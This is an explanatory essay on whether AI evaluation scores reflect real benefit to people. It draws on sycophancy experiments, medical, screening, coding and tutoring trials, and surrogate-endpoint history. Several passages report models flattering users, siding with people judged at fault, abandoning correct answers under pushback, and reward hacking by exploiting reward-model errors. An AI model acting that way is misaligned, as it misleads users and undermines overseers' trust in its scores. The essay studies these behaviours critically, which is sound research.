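The episode showed that users can approve of a sycophantic model, but not whether such a model harms them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The voters had no obvious reason to flatter the posters, although they aren't the final authority on morals and their verdicts probably reflect American norms.

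The same researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a dispute and imagined being the person whom readers had judged to be wrong. Each then read an AI response that either took that person's side or agreed with the readers. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Everyone then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much sycophancy changed their answers.

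| Question | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.0 points | +1.0 point |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Quality of the response | 9 per cent higher | 9 per cent higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. It probably made them less willing to repair the conflict because its responses mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The results are strong evidence that people can approve more of a response that leaves them less inclined to apologise. It is less certain that the people in the second experiment were worse off, because nobody judged who was at fault in their conflicts and the researchers measured people's intentions, not their actions.

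People also tend to choose sycophancy when they can compare it with something else. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to report that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to report that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they seem to have chosen it more for company than for advice.

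*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a set of related experiments in which agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. Afterwards, people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They also rated the agreeable responses as better.

Other evidence is more favourable to the chatbots. The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used an ordinary language model whose writing was measurably sycophantic. Talking to it still made people's choices more alike on average, and more accurate on questions with a right answer. A more sycophantic version made choices converge less. The paper also found little evidence that users' choices or market forces push developers towards more distorting models, which is hard to reconcile with the 54.6 per cent figure.

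The benefits in that experiment came from using AI advice at all, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. Advice can improve people's decisions overall and still be worse than it would be without the flattery. The subject also matters, because a chatbot with the right answer can politely correct a factual mistake, but there is no answer to look up in a quarrel with a friend. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* acknowledges that the effects may be worse in politics and conflicts between groups.

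Sycophancy was still easy to measure in late 2026. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that a model without special instructions agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on a benchmark of opinions about language technology. It agreed 54.8 per cent of the time when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 89.5 per cent when instructed to be strongly sycophantic. The 71.7 per cent figure overstates the problem because the model would sometimes have given the same view as the user anyway, so the 17-point drop under the accuracy instructions is a better guide.

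Measurements of sycophancy on factual questions also need careful reading. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that an earlier study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases on medical and mathematical questions. But models switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed with them in only 14.7 per cent of cases, though that is still a lot for medical questions.

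### How far do the remedies go?

Training on human ratings has greatly improved chatbots, as it did with InstructGPT, and this is strong evidence for using ratings. Gao and colleagues' curves would lead us to expect this improvement, because the gold score rises before it falls. But early gains don't show that giving ratings more weight, or training on them for longer, will help again.

Developers can also limit the optimisation, usually by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score the model could reach at a given divergence, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Outside such experiments, developers have no gold score for deciding when to stop. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the allowed divergence grow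 with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Even a strict limit can fail when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that a model can then get an enormous reward by very occasionally producing a response with a huge error in its reward, while its overall behaviour barely changes and its value to users doesn't improve.

Too much caution can also make results worse. One cautious approach is to train against the worst case among many plausible versions of the reward. In the benchmark used by *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard method of this kind reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary training.

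Another option is to collect fresh ratings as the model changes and retrain on them, so that the reward model learns about the strange responses that optimisation produces. If the curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × ln(k) to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but that the gains shrink with each round.

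These methods all make the reward model predict raters' preferences more reliably. They do nothing about flattery if raters prefer it, because even a perfect model of their preferences would reward it.

Better raters might help with that. OpenAI's expert testers noticed a problem that ordinary users' reactions didn't reveal, and the company has since promised to give such judgements more weight and to block a release over them even when the metrics look good. But this is only one anecdote, and the testers' complaint was mostly about tone and style, not sycophancy. Even expert raters also can't see what happens after a conversation. An experienced tester may recognise flattery but can't tell whether the user went on to apologise to a friend.

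Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having people keep revising the objective. They proved that this can reliably improve matters if people include the attributes that matter most at each step, and if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update was a correction of this sort, and it took only days because the flattery was obvious. A slow decline in people's willingness to make up after an argument would be much harder to notice, and people can't add a missing attribute to the objective until they notice it is missing.

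Developers can name such attributes in advance in written principles. OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the April update. The update was still released because no test required for release checked whether the model followed this principle. OpenAI has since said it is adding such tests.

Principles can have an effect when they are given to a model directly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, an instruction to put accuracy first, in effect a short written principle, removed a good part of the model's agreement with users. When people wrote with the model's help, the version with this instruction also led them to expand their drafts more than a mildly sycophantic version did, but the quality of the finished writing did not differ significantly.

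## Do high scores turn into benefit when people use the systems?

A rating can't measure what happens after a conversation ends. To find out whether a system helps people, researchers have to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare their outcomes. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who gets the system, so the groups are unlikely to differ much at the start. Such evidence is scarce. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers on evaluating AI, of which 83 per cent included technical performance, 30 per cent included measures centred on people and only 15 per cent combined the two.

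The trials below start from scores such as results on medical exam questions, not from win rates or prediction loss. These scores are closer to what people want, so where they fail to predict benefit, prediction loss is unlikely to do better.

### Medical advice at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

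The researchers, most of them at Oxford, then recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to work through one or two scenarios each. They randomly assigned participants to get help from one of three models or to join a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models and their users got each answer right.

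| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Person names one in their final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone picks the best action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Person picks the best action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

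The first three rows show performance dropping at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information. Second, people were barely better at picking out the right conditions than if they had chosen at random from the model's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right, while 39 per cent of the conditions people listed were right.

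The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The control group's odds of naming a condition correctly were 1.76 times those of people using a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. On their own, the models were much worse at choosing what to do than at naming conditions, so performance fell less when people used them. The trial is therefore better evidence that these chatbots gave people no advantage over a search engine than that people spoiled nearly perfect advice.

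Exam results would not have predicted this. The researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. A language model playing the patient was also a poor substitute for human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. Caban describes a similar problem with simulated shoppers, where an AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

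The main weakness is that nobody in the trial was ill. People with real symptoms might take more care, or they might be too frightened to think clearly. They also wouldn't have the written description of their case that participants could copy from. The scenarios covered common conditions. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models are now old.

### More cancers found, but how many lives saved?

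A Swedish trial of breast screening had a better result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, and it helped them look for cancer. In the other, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

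The researchers counted the cancers that screening found and the interval cancers, which came to light before the next screening or within two years of the last scheduled one. Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the total, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who did not have cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, earlier results from the trial showed a 29 per cent increase in cancers detected and a 44 per cent cut in radiologists' reading. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which were slightly less common with AI.)

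Detection is a surrogate, an early or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Women go to screening to avoid dying of breast cancer or needing harsh treatment, and finding more cancers doesn't always help with that. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Others would have been just as curable at the next screening. If a cancer is already beyond treatment, an earlier diagnosis only means the patient knows about it for longer.

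Interval cancers are a better surrogate, because they are cancers that screening missed and that became apparent fairly soon afterwards. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which is 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent.

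The published rates give a rough idea of what the extra detection achieved. They imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The number found at screening is then

interval cancers × sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)

where sensitivity is the share that screening found. This gives about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. So AI-supported screening found some 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up afterwards. Chance affects both differences, but it looks as if most of the extra cancers would have surfaced later than the trial could observe, or never. Finding the first kind early may save lives, while finding the second kind can only do harm.

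Encouragingly, AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though the researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Even if AI only matched the usual method on health, saving radiologists' time would be a benefit. It will take much longer to establish whether AI reduces deaths.

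### Feeling faster and being slower

By early 2025, programming benchmarks suggested that AI would save experienced developers a lot of time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available at the time.

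The measure was the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1. The table shows what people expected, what the developers felt had happened, and the measured result. The last column applies each figure to a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | One-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 minutes |
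| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they weren't simply bad at judging time. But they misjudged the difference AI made, and their estimate of it hardly changed after they had used it. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster, though the evidence for that explanation is unclear. Developers can sincerely recommend a tool that slows them down, just as people can like a flattering chatbot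 that does them no good.

The study included only 16 developers, so the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. They also knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant could help them less than it would help a newcomer. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming.

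The result was also soon out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for ten developers from the first study and by 4 per cent for the 47 new ones. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had chosen not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time spent on each task. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

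Most of this would make AI look less useful than it was, since the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected it to help most. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report that the newer models do speed developers up materially. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this to some extent. It estimated a time saving of 6 per cent across all tasks and 12 per cent on those where developers had predicted a substantial gain. If that is right, developers' expectations were a better guide than in the first study. But their refusal to work without AI isn't itself good evidence that it speeds them up, because developers in the first study also thought AI was helping them.

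### Code that passes the tests

Writing code faster helps a project only if the project can use the code. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, gives a model 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs automated tests on its solutions. In March 2026, METR compared these test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The solutions came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

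Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as the maximum, so a model with 34 per cent of its solutions accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. On average, a model's score from maintainers was 24 percentage points below its score from the tests.

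Some of the rejected solutions had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the problem at all. The benchmark therefore overstated how much of the code was ready to use. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review. With similar feedback, the models might have got more of their code ready, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

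Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change may reject other correct solutions. METR checked 27 problems for this mistake and found it in one. The tests in this sample were much more often too lenient.

### Learning with AI and without it

Students can do better work with AI while learning less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm. A fair test of an AI tutor therefore has to measure how well students perform without it after using it.

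Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports such a test in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, and the others had their usual lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and a teacher introduced the topic and led a discussion afterwards. Guiding questions appeared in 76 per cent of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2 per cent.

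The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more in mathematics over eight weeks, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google and Fab AI equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that typical progress there is only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

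An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which is reassuring because Google was testing its own product. But the plausible range for the effect is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial started with 1,763 students, while its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists 1,637 at the final test and 1,423 in the balanced panel. The classes with Gemini also got devices and a new lesson format, and the trial can't separate their effects from the AI's.

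The Tennessee trial had a similar difficulty and a less impressive result. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned year groups in 18 middle schools to use the practice website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Students who were behind in mathematics used it in daily sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which often included software without a conversational AI. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the tutor, based on earlier research.

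Most students barely used Khanmigo as a tutor. Although 96 per cent tried it, the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen student who wants one, but that most students don't use it that way.

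In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, emphasises a different figure from the trial, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. This is a reasonable estimate of the whole programme's effect on students who stay in it, but it doesn't show that the AI contributed, because no group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

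Students at a US university seem to have done worse with an AI tutor built into their courses. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested the tutor in a randomised trial, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, cite the trial as one of the major studies in which students did worse with AI.

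Li and colleagues found the opposite in their own trial, which covered 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including coaches that asked questions, practice tutors and simulated clients, and were randomly assigned to introduce them immediately or a term later. The researchers compared each class's results on supervised exams, taken without AI, with its results in earlier years. The tools raised exam scores by 0.26 standard deviations in the analysis of class averages and by 0.32 in the analysis of individual students.

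Course evaluations and recorded engagement did not change significantly, so a university that judged the tools by these measures would have missed the improvement. The researchers excluded classes whose exams allowed AI, which was sensible, but they adopted this rule only after the trial had begun. It is also unclear how much scores would improve on an exam written by somebody else, because instructors who design a practice tool may fit it closely to their own exam.

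Li and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Liu's to who designed the tools. That is plausible, but no class in their trial received a centrally designed tool for comparison. An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning either. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay in a supervised session, some with access to off-the-shelf AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the advantage remained a week later. The quality of their essays changed little.

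### What separates the cases?

The table sets the main trials side by side.

| Trial | AI tested | Who decided how to use it | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, medical advice | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Members of the public | No better choice of action, fewer conditions named |
| Gommers and colleagues, breast screening | Mammography AI, 2021–22 | The screening programme | More cancers found, effect on deaths unknown |
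| Becker and colleagues, programming | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Experienced developers | 19% slower |
| METR, programming | Tools from late 2025 | Experienced developers | 4% and 18% faster, neither significant |
| Google and Fab AI, school mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Teachers | +0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, remedial mathematics | Khanmigo | Students, in compulsory sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 |
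| Li and colleagues, university courses | Various tools, 2025–26 | Instructors | +0.26 to +0.32 |

Benefits seem more likely when someone has planned how the AI fits into the work. In Sweden, the software processed every examination, and patients didn't have to know what to ask it. Teachers in Sierra Leone and instructors at the 19 universities built lessons around their tools. In the Oxford and Tennessee trials, results depended heavily on whether people asked for help and what they told the system, and neither the public nor the students did this very well.

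The best direct evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that varied the structure. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) had some students keep practising until they got three answers in a row right. This rule alone did not improve later test results. Combining it with an AI tutor produced the most promising results, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

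There are exceptions in both directions. Students did worse with Liu and colleagues' tutor even though it was part of the course, while undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more with an ordinary chatbot. The first METR trial shows that expert users don't guarantee a benefit either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. The trials are also few and differ in country, subject, model and outcome, so several other explanations would fit about as well.

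Another possibility is that the benefit depends on how much still has to happen after the system produces its output. When screening finds a cancer, a hospital already has a procedure for what comes next. When a chatbot mentions meningitis, the person has to notice it among the other suggestions, believe it and go to hospital. A program that passes its tests still has to satisfy a maintainer. Each extra step is another chance for a good answer to be wasted, and the score usually measures only the system's output.

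Newer models have probably changed the result for programmers in less than a year. For medical advice, Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but don't know whether their users will do better. A model that asked the right follow-up questions could find out about symptoms the user left out, and one that gave a single clear recommendation would leave people less to sort through. An exam that supplies all the facts and asks for one answer tests neither skill.

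*StudentBench* (2026) provides a way to test how well new AI models tutor people as the models come out. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and scores the tutors by how much the students learn. The AI tutors plan the lessons, teach by text and write the practice problems. On material for the Graduate Record Examination, a test for graduate school admission, students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones.

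## What must a measure satisfy to track human benefit?

StudentBench scores an AI tutor by how much its students learn, which is close to measuring the benefit itself. But developers change their models far more often than anyone can run a trial on people, so they will go on relying on quicker scores. A quick score is good evidence that people are better off if it meets six conditions:

1. The people using the score can say who should benefit and what counts as a benefit.
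2. Systems with better scores tend to produce better outcomes for those people.
3. The outcome improves when developers raise the score by the methods they actually use.
4. It goes on improving when they push the score as high as they can.
5. The score, or another one reported beside it, picks up harms and later effects.
6. Somebody keeps checking the score against the outcome, because the link between them can change.

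A training objective only has to produce a useful system, so it doesn't need to meet most of these requirements. They apply when someone offers the score as evidence of benefit.

Even if a score is correlated with good outcomes, raising the score may not bring them about. In the 1980s, doctors assumed that it would when they prescribed certain heart drugs, and patients died as a result.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

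Heart attack survivors often have premature heartbeats. These were a known risk factor for sudden death, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), but nobody knew whether suppressing them with drugs would make death less likely. The trial's doctors first found patients whose premature beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly gave them a drug or a placebo. The drugs were therefore almost certain to do well on the surrogate measure, the suppression of premature beats.

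The investigators stopped testing two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, when they saw how many patients were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The death rates were 8.3 per cent and 3.5 per cent, a difference of one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

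The association was real. Premature beats are partly a sign of a damaged heart, so patients who have more of them die more often. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and evidently made fatal rhythms more likely in another way.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* warns against generalizing too far from the result. CAST enrolled high-risk patients six days to two years after a heart attack, and doctors have often applied its findings to other heart conditions without direct evidence. So a surrogate can fail for one treatment and one group of patients and still be valid for others.

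In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to satisfy. *Informed decision‐making* gives his criterion in symbols. Let T be the true outcome, such as death, S(t) the surrogate's readings up to time t, and Z the treatment. The hazard λT(t) is the risk of the outcome at time t for somebody who has escaped it so far. The main requirement is

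λT(t | S(t), Z) = λT(t | S(t))

where the bar means "given". In words, once you know a patient's surrogate readings, finding out which treatment they had should tell you nothing more about their risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome,

λT(t | S(t)) ≠ λT(t)

and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average risk of the outcome.

An invented example shows what the main requirement rules out. Suppose 10 per cent of patients with frequent premature beats die, compared with 4 per cent of the rest, and a drug cuts the share who have them, which is the surrogate, from 60 per cent to 20. If the surrogate captures the drug's whole effect on deaths, they fall from 7.6 per cent to 5.2. But if the drug also kills another 5 patients in 100 in a way that doesn't show up in their heartbeats, deaths rise to 10.2 per cent, even though the surrogate improves by the same amount.

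The same test applies to AI if Z is how a developer trained a system, S is the system's score, and T is what happens to people. Self-play scores in Hanabi clearly fail the test, because programs with nearly equal scores performed very differently with people, depending on how their developers had trained them.

Prediction loss comes closer to being a good surrogate, but only for ability, not for benefit to users. It works fairly well when a developer changes a model's design, and less well when the developer changes the training text.

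Statisticians mostly regard Prentice's standard as too strict to apply literally. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, because the surrogate has to account for the whole effect of the treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for writing up trials, considers it important as a concept but of limited use in practice. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* describes meta-analysis as the other classical method, in which researchers collect many trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. Meta-analysis would suit AI well, because a score doesn't have to be perfect to pass. But it requires many trials that measure the same outcome, and so far the trials of tutors, coding assistants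 and medical chatbots are few and measure different things.

### What counts as a benefit, and to whom?

CAST had an unusually clear target, because patients and doctors agreed that survival was what mattered. With most uses of AI, people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anyone is better off.

Philosophers usually sort accounts of well-being into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On the first, a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and on the second, to the extent that they get what they want. On the third, some things, such as knowledge, health, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. How well the sycophantic chatbots in the earlier experiments served their users depends on which account we use.

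| Account of benefit | What researchers would measure | Verdict on a sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Good experience | How people feel, both at the time and later | Probably good at first, though a lasting quarrel could outweigh that |
| Satisfied preferences | What people choose, ideally once they know the consequences | Good on the face of it, since over half chose it from three chatbots, but they might not if they knew its effects |
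| A list of goods | Friendships, accurate beliefs, skills | Bad, since people became surer they were right and less willing to make up |

All three accounts have well-known problems. A person can feel good because someone is deceiving them. People can want things because of false beliefs, or want things they later regret. Whoever writes the list of goods may impose their own tastes on everyone else. A developer doesn't have to choose between the accounts before measuring anything, because they often agree. For example, dying of a cancer that screening could have caught in time is bad on all three. But where they disagree, reporting benefit as a single number hides someone's choice between them.

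AI also affects people other than the user. When someone talks to a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the friend has as much to lose as the user. AI proofs help people who need a theorem to be true, but many young mathematicians have lost some motivation.

Averages raise a similar problem. Suppose one tutor raises the scores of the stronger half of a class by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers those of the weaker half by 0.1, while another raises everyone's by 0.15. The first tutor produces the higher average gain, 0.2, yet many teachers would choose the second. Statistics can't determine which result is better.

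The people who write a test influence whose benefit it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. Elite Western institutions had made most of the popular benchmarks. A high average score on such a test is weak evidence that a model will be useful to somebody in Sierra Leone. Branford and Kraft also count the people who write and label the test questions as affected, since many do this work for low and unstable pay.

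### When people adopt the score as their goal

A score can also change what people want, which Nguyen calls value capture. A person whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to pursue that version instead. For example, someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up walking on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000 steps.

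Players can drop a game's narrow aim when the game ends, but a number used at work or in school has no such end. Choi and colleagues suspected value capture among Go professionals. Something similar may have happened to mathematicians, if they came to care more about who proved a theorem first than about understanding it.

Value capture differs from Goodhart's law, in which the proxy rises while people still want the target and don't get it. With value capture, people stop wanting the target, which makes the damage harder to detect. Suppose a chess website surveys its members and finds that satisfaction closely follows their ratings. Stronger players may enjoy chess more, or the site may have taught its members to judge an evening's chess by whether their rating went up. In the second case, the rating has become a good measure of benefit on the preference account, since members now want rating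 points. Somebody who thinks the fun and friendship were the real goods would say that members have lost them and that the survey can't detect the loss.

Adopting a number as a goal can help. A runner who sets out to beat 50 minutes may train harder and enjoy it more than one who just wants to be fit. It becomes a problem when pursuing the number no longer serves the person's reason for adopting it, but they keep pursuing it anyway.

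### How do winning and predicting do?

The table applies the six conditions to the two measures, using the evidence from the earlier experiments and trials.

| Condition | Win rate | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Says who benefits, and how | No. It records only who won | No. It records only how well a model fits what people wrote |
| Goes with better outcomes | Weakly for game partners. A program's self-play score had a correlation of 0.17 to 0.45 with people's ratings | Strongly for benchmark scores (−0.93), weakly for whether customer-service agents would use a reply |
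| Outcome improves when developers raise the score | Sometimes. Professional Go players improved once they had study tools, but hardly at all from AlphaGo's victories alone | Yes for general ability. But users preferred a small tuned model to an untuned one over a hundred times larger |
| Survives hard optimisation | Yes in formal proof. No in CoastRunners, where the boat that scored highly never finished | Partly. Longer training improved one base model but made it worse after fine-tuning |
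| Picks up harms and later effects | No. A win looks the same whether the loser learned something or gave up chess | No. A wrong drug dose barely changes the average |
| Somebody keeps checking it against outcomes | Mostly only against further game results | Often against benchmarks, seldom against what happens to users |

Neither measure shows who benefits, and better measurement can't fix this, because the person using the score has to specify who should benefit. Once they have, the score may be more useful than it seemed, though not always in the obvious way. For example, a chess club that wants beginners to have close games can use Elo ratings to pair players whose expected score is near 0.5. For that purpose, a program that wins every game is the worst opponent the club could offer.

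Prediction loss can also be practically the same as the benefit someone wants. If they want to store text in as little space as possible, a lower loss means smaller files. This is rare, just as a win in Lean is rarely a proof of exactly the theorem a mathematician wanted. Most people who use a chatbot aren't looking for small files or a likely next word.

A measure needs rechecking even if it has worked for years. The link between loss and human reading times reversed as models grew, and METR's first result for programmers was out of date within about a year. Even an excellent validation from 2024 may therefore provide little evidence about a model released in 2026.

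### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

Most developers now report benchmark scores, rather than win rates or loss, when they announce a model. Benchmarks seem closer to what people want, since they can cover medicine, law or fairness.

The 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity for only about half. Some 78 per cent of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Exact matching of answers contributed to the score in 81 per cent of benchmarks, and human ratings in 13 per cent. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty, so readers often can't tell whether a one-point lead reflects a better model or chance.

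Many test makers used whatever questions were available, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a language model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers, which are harder for it.

The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

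- define what they are measuring
- keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score
- choose questions that represent the whole task
- explain the limits of any material they reuse
- check whether models have already seen the questions
- report uncertainty
- study the mistakes models make
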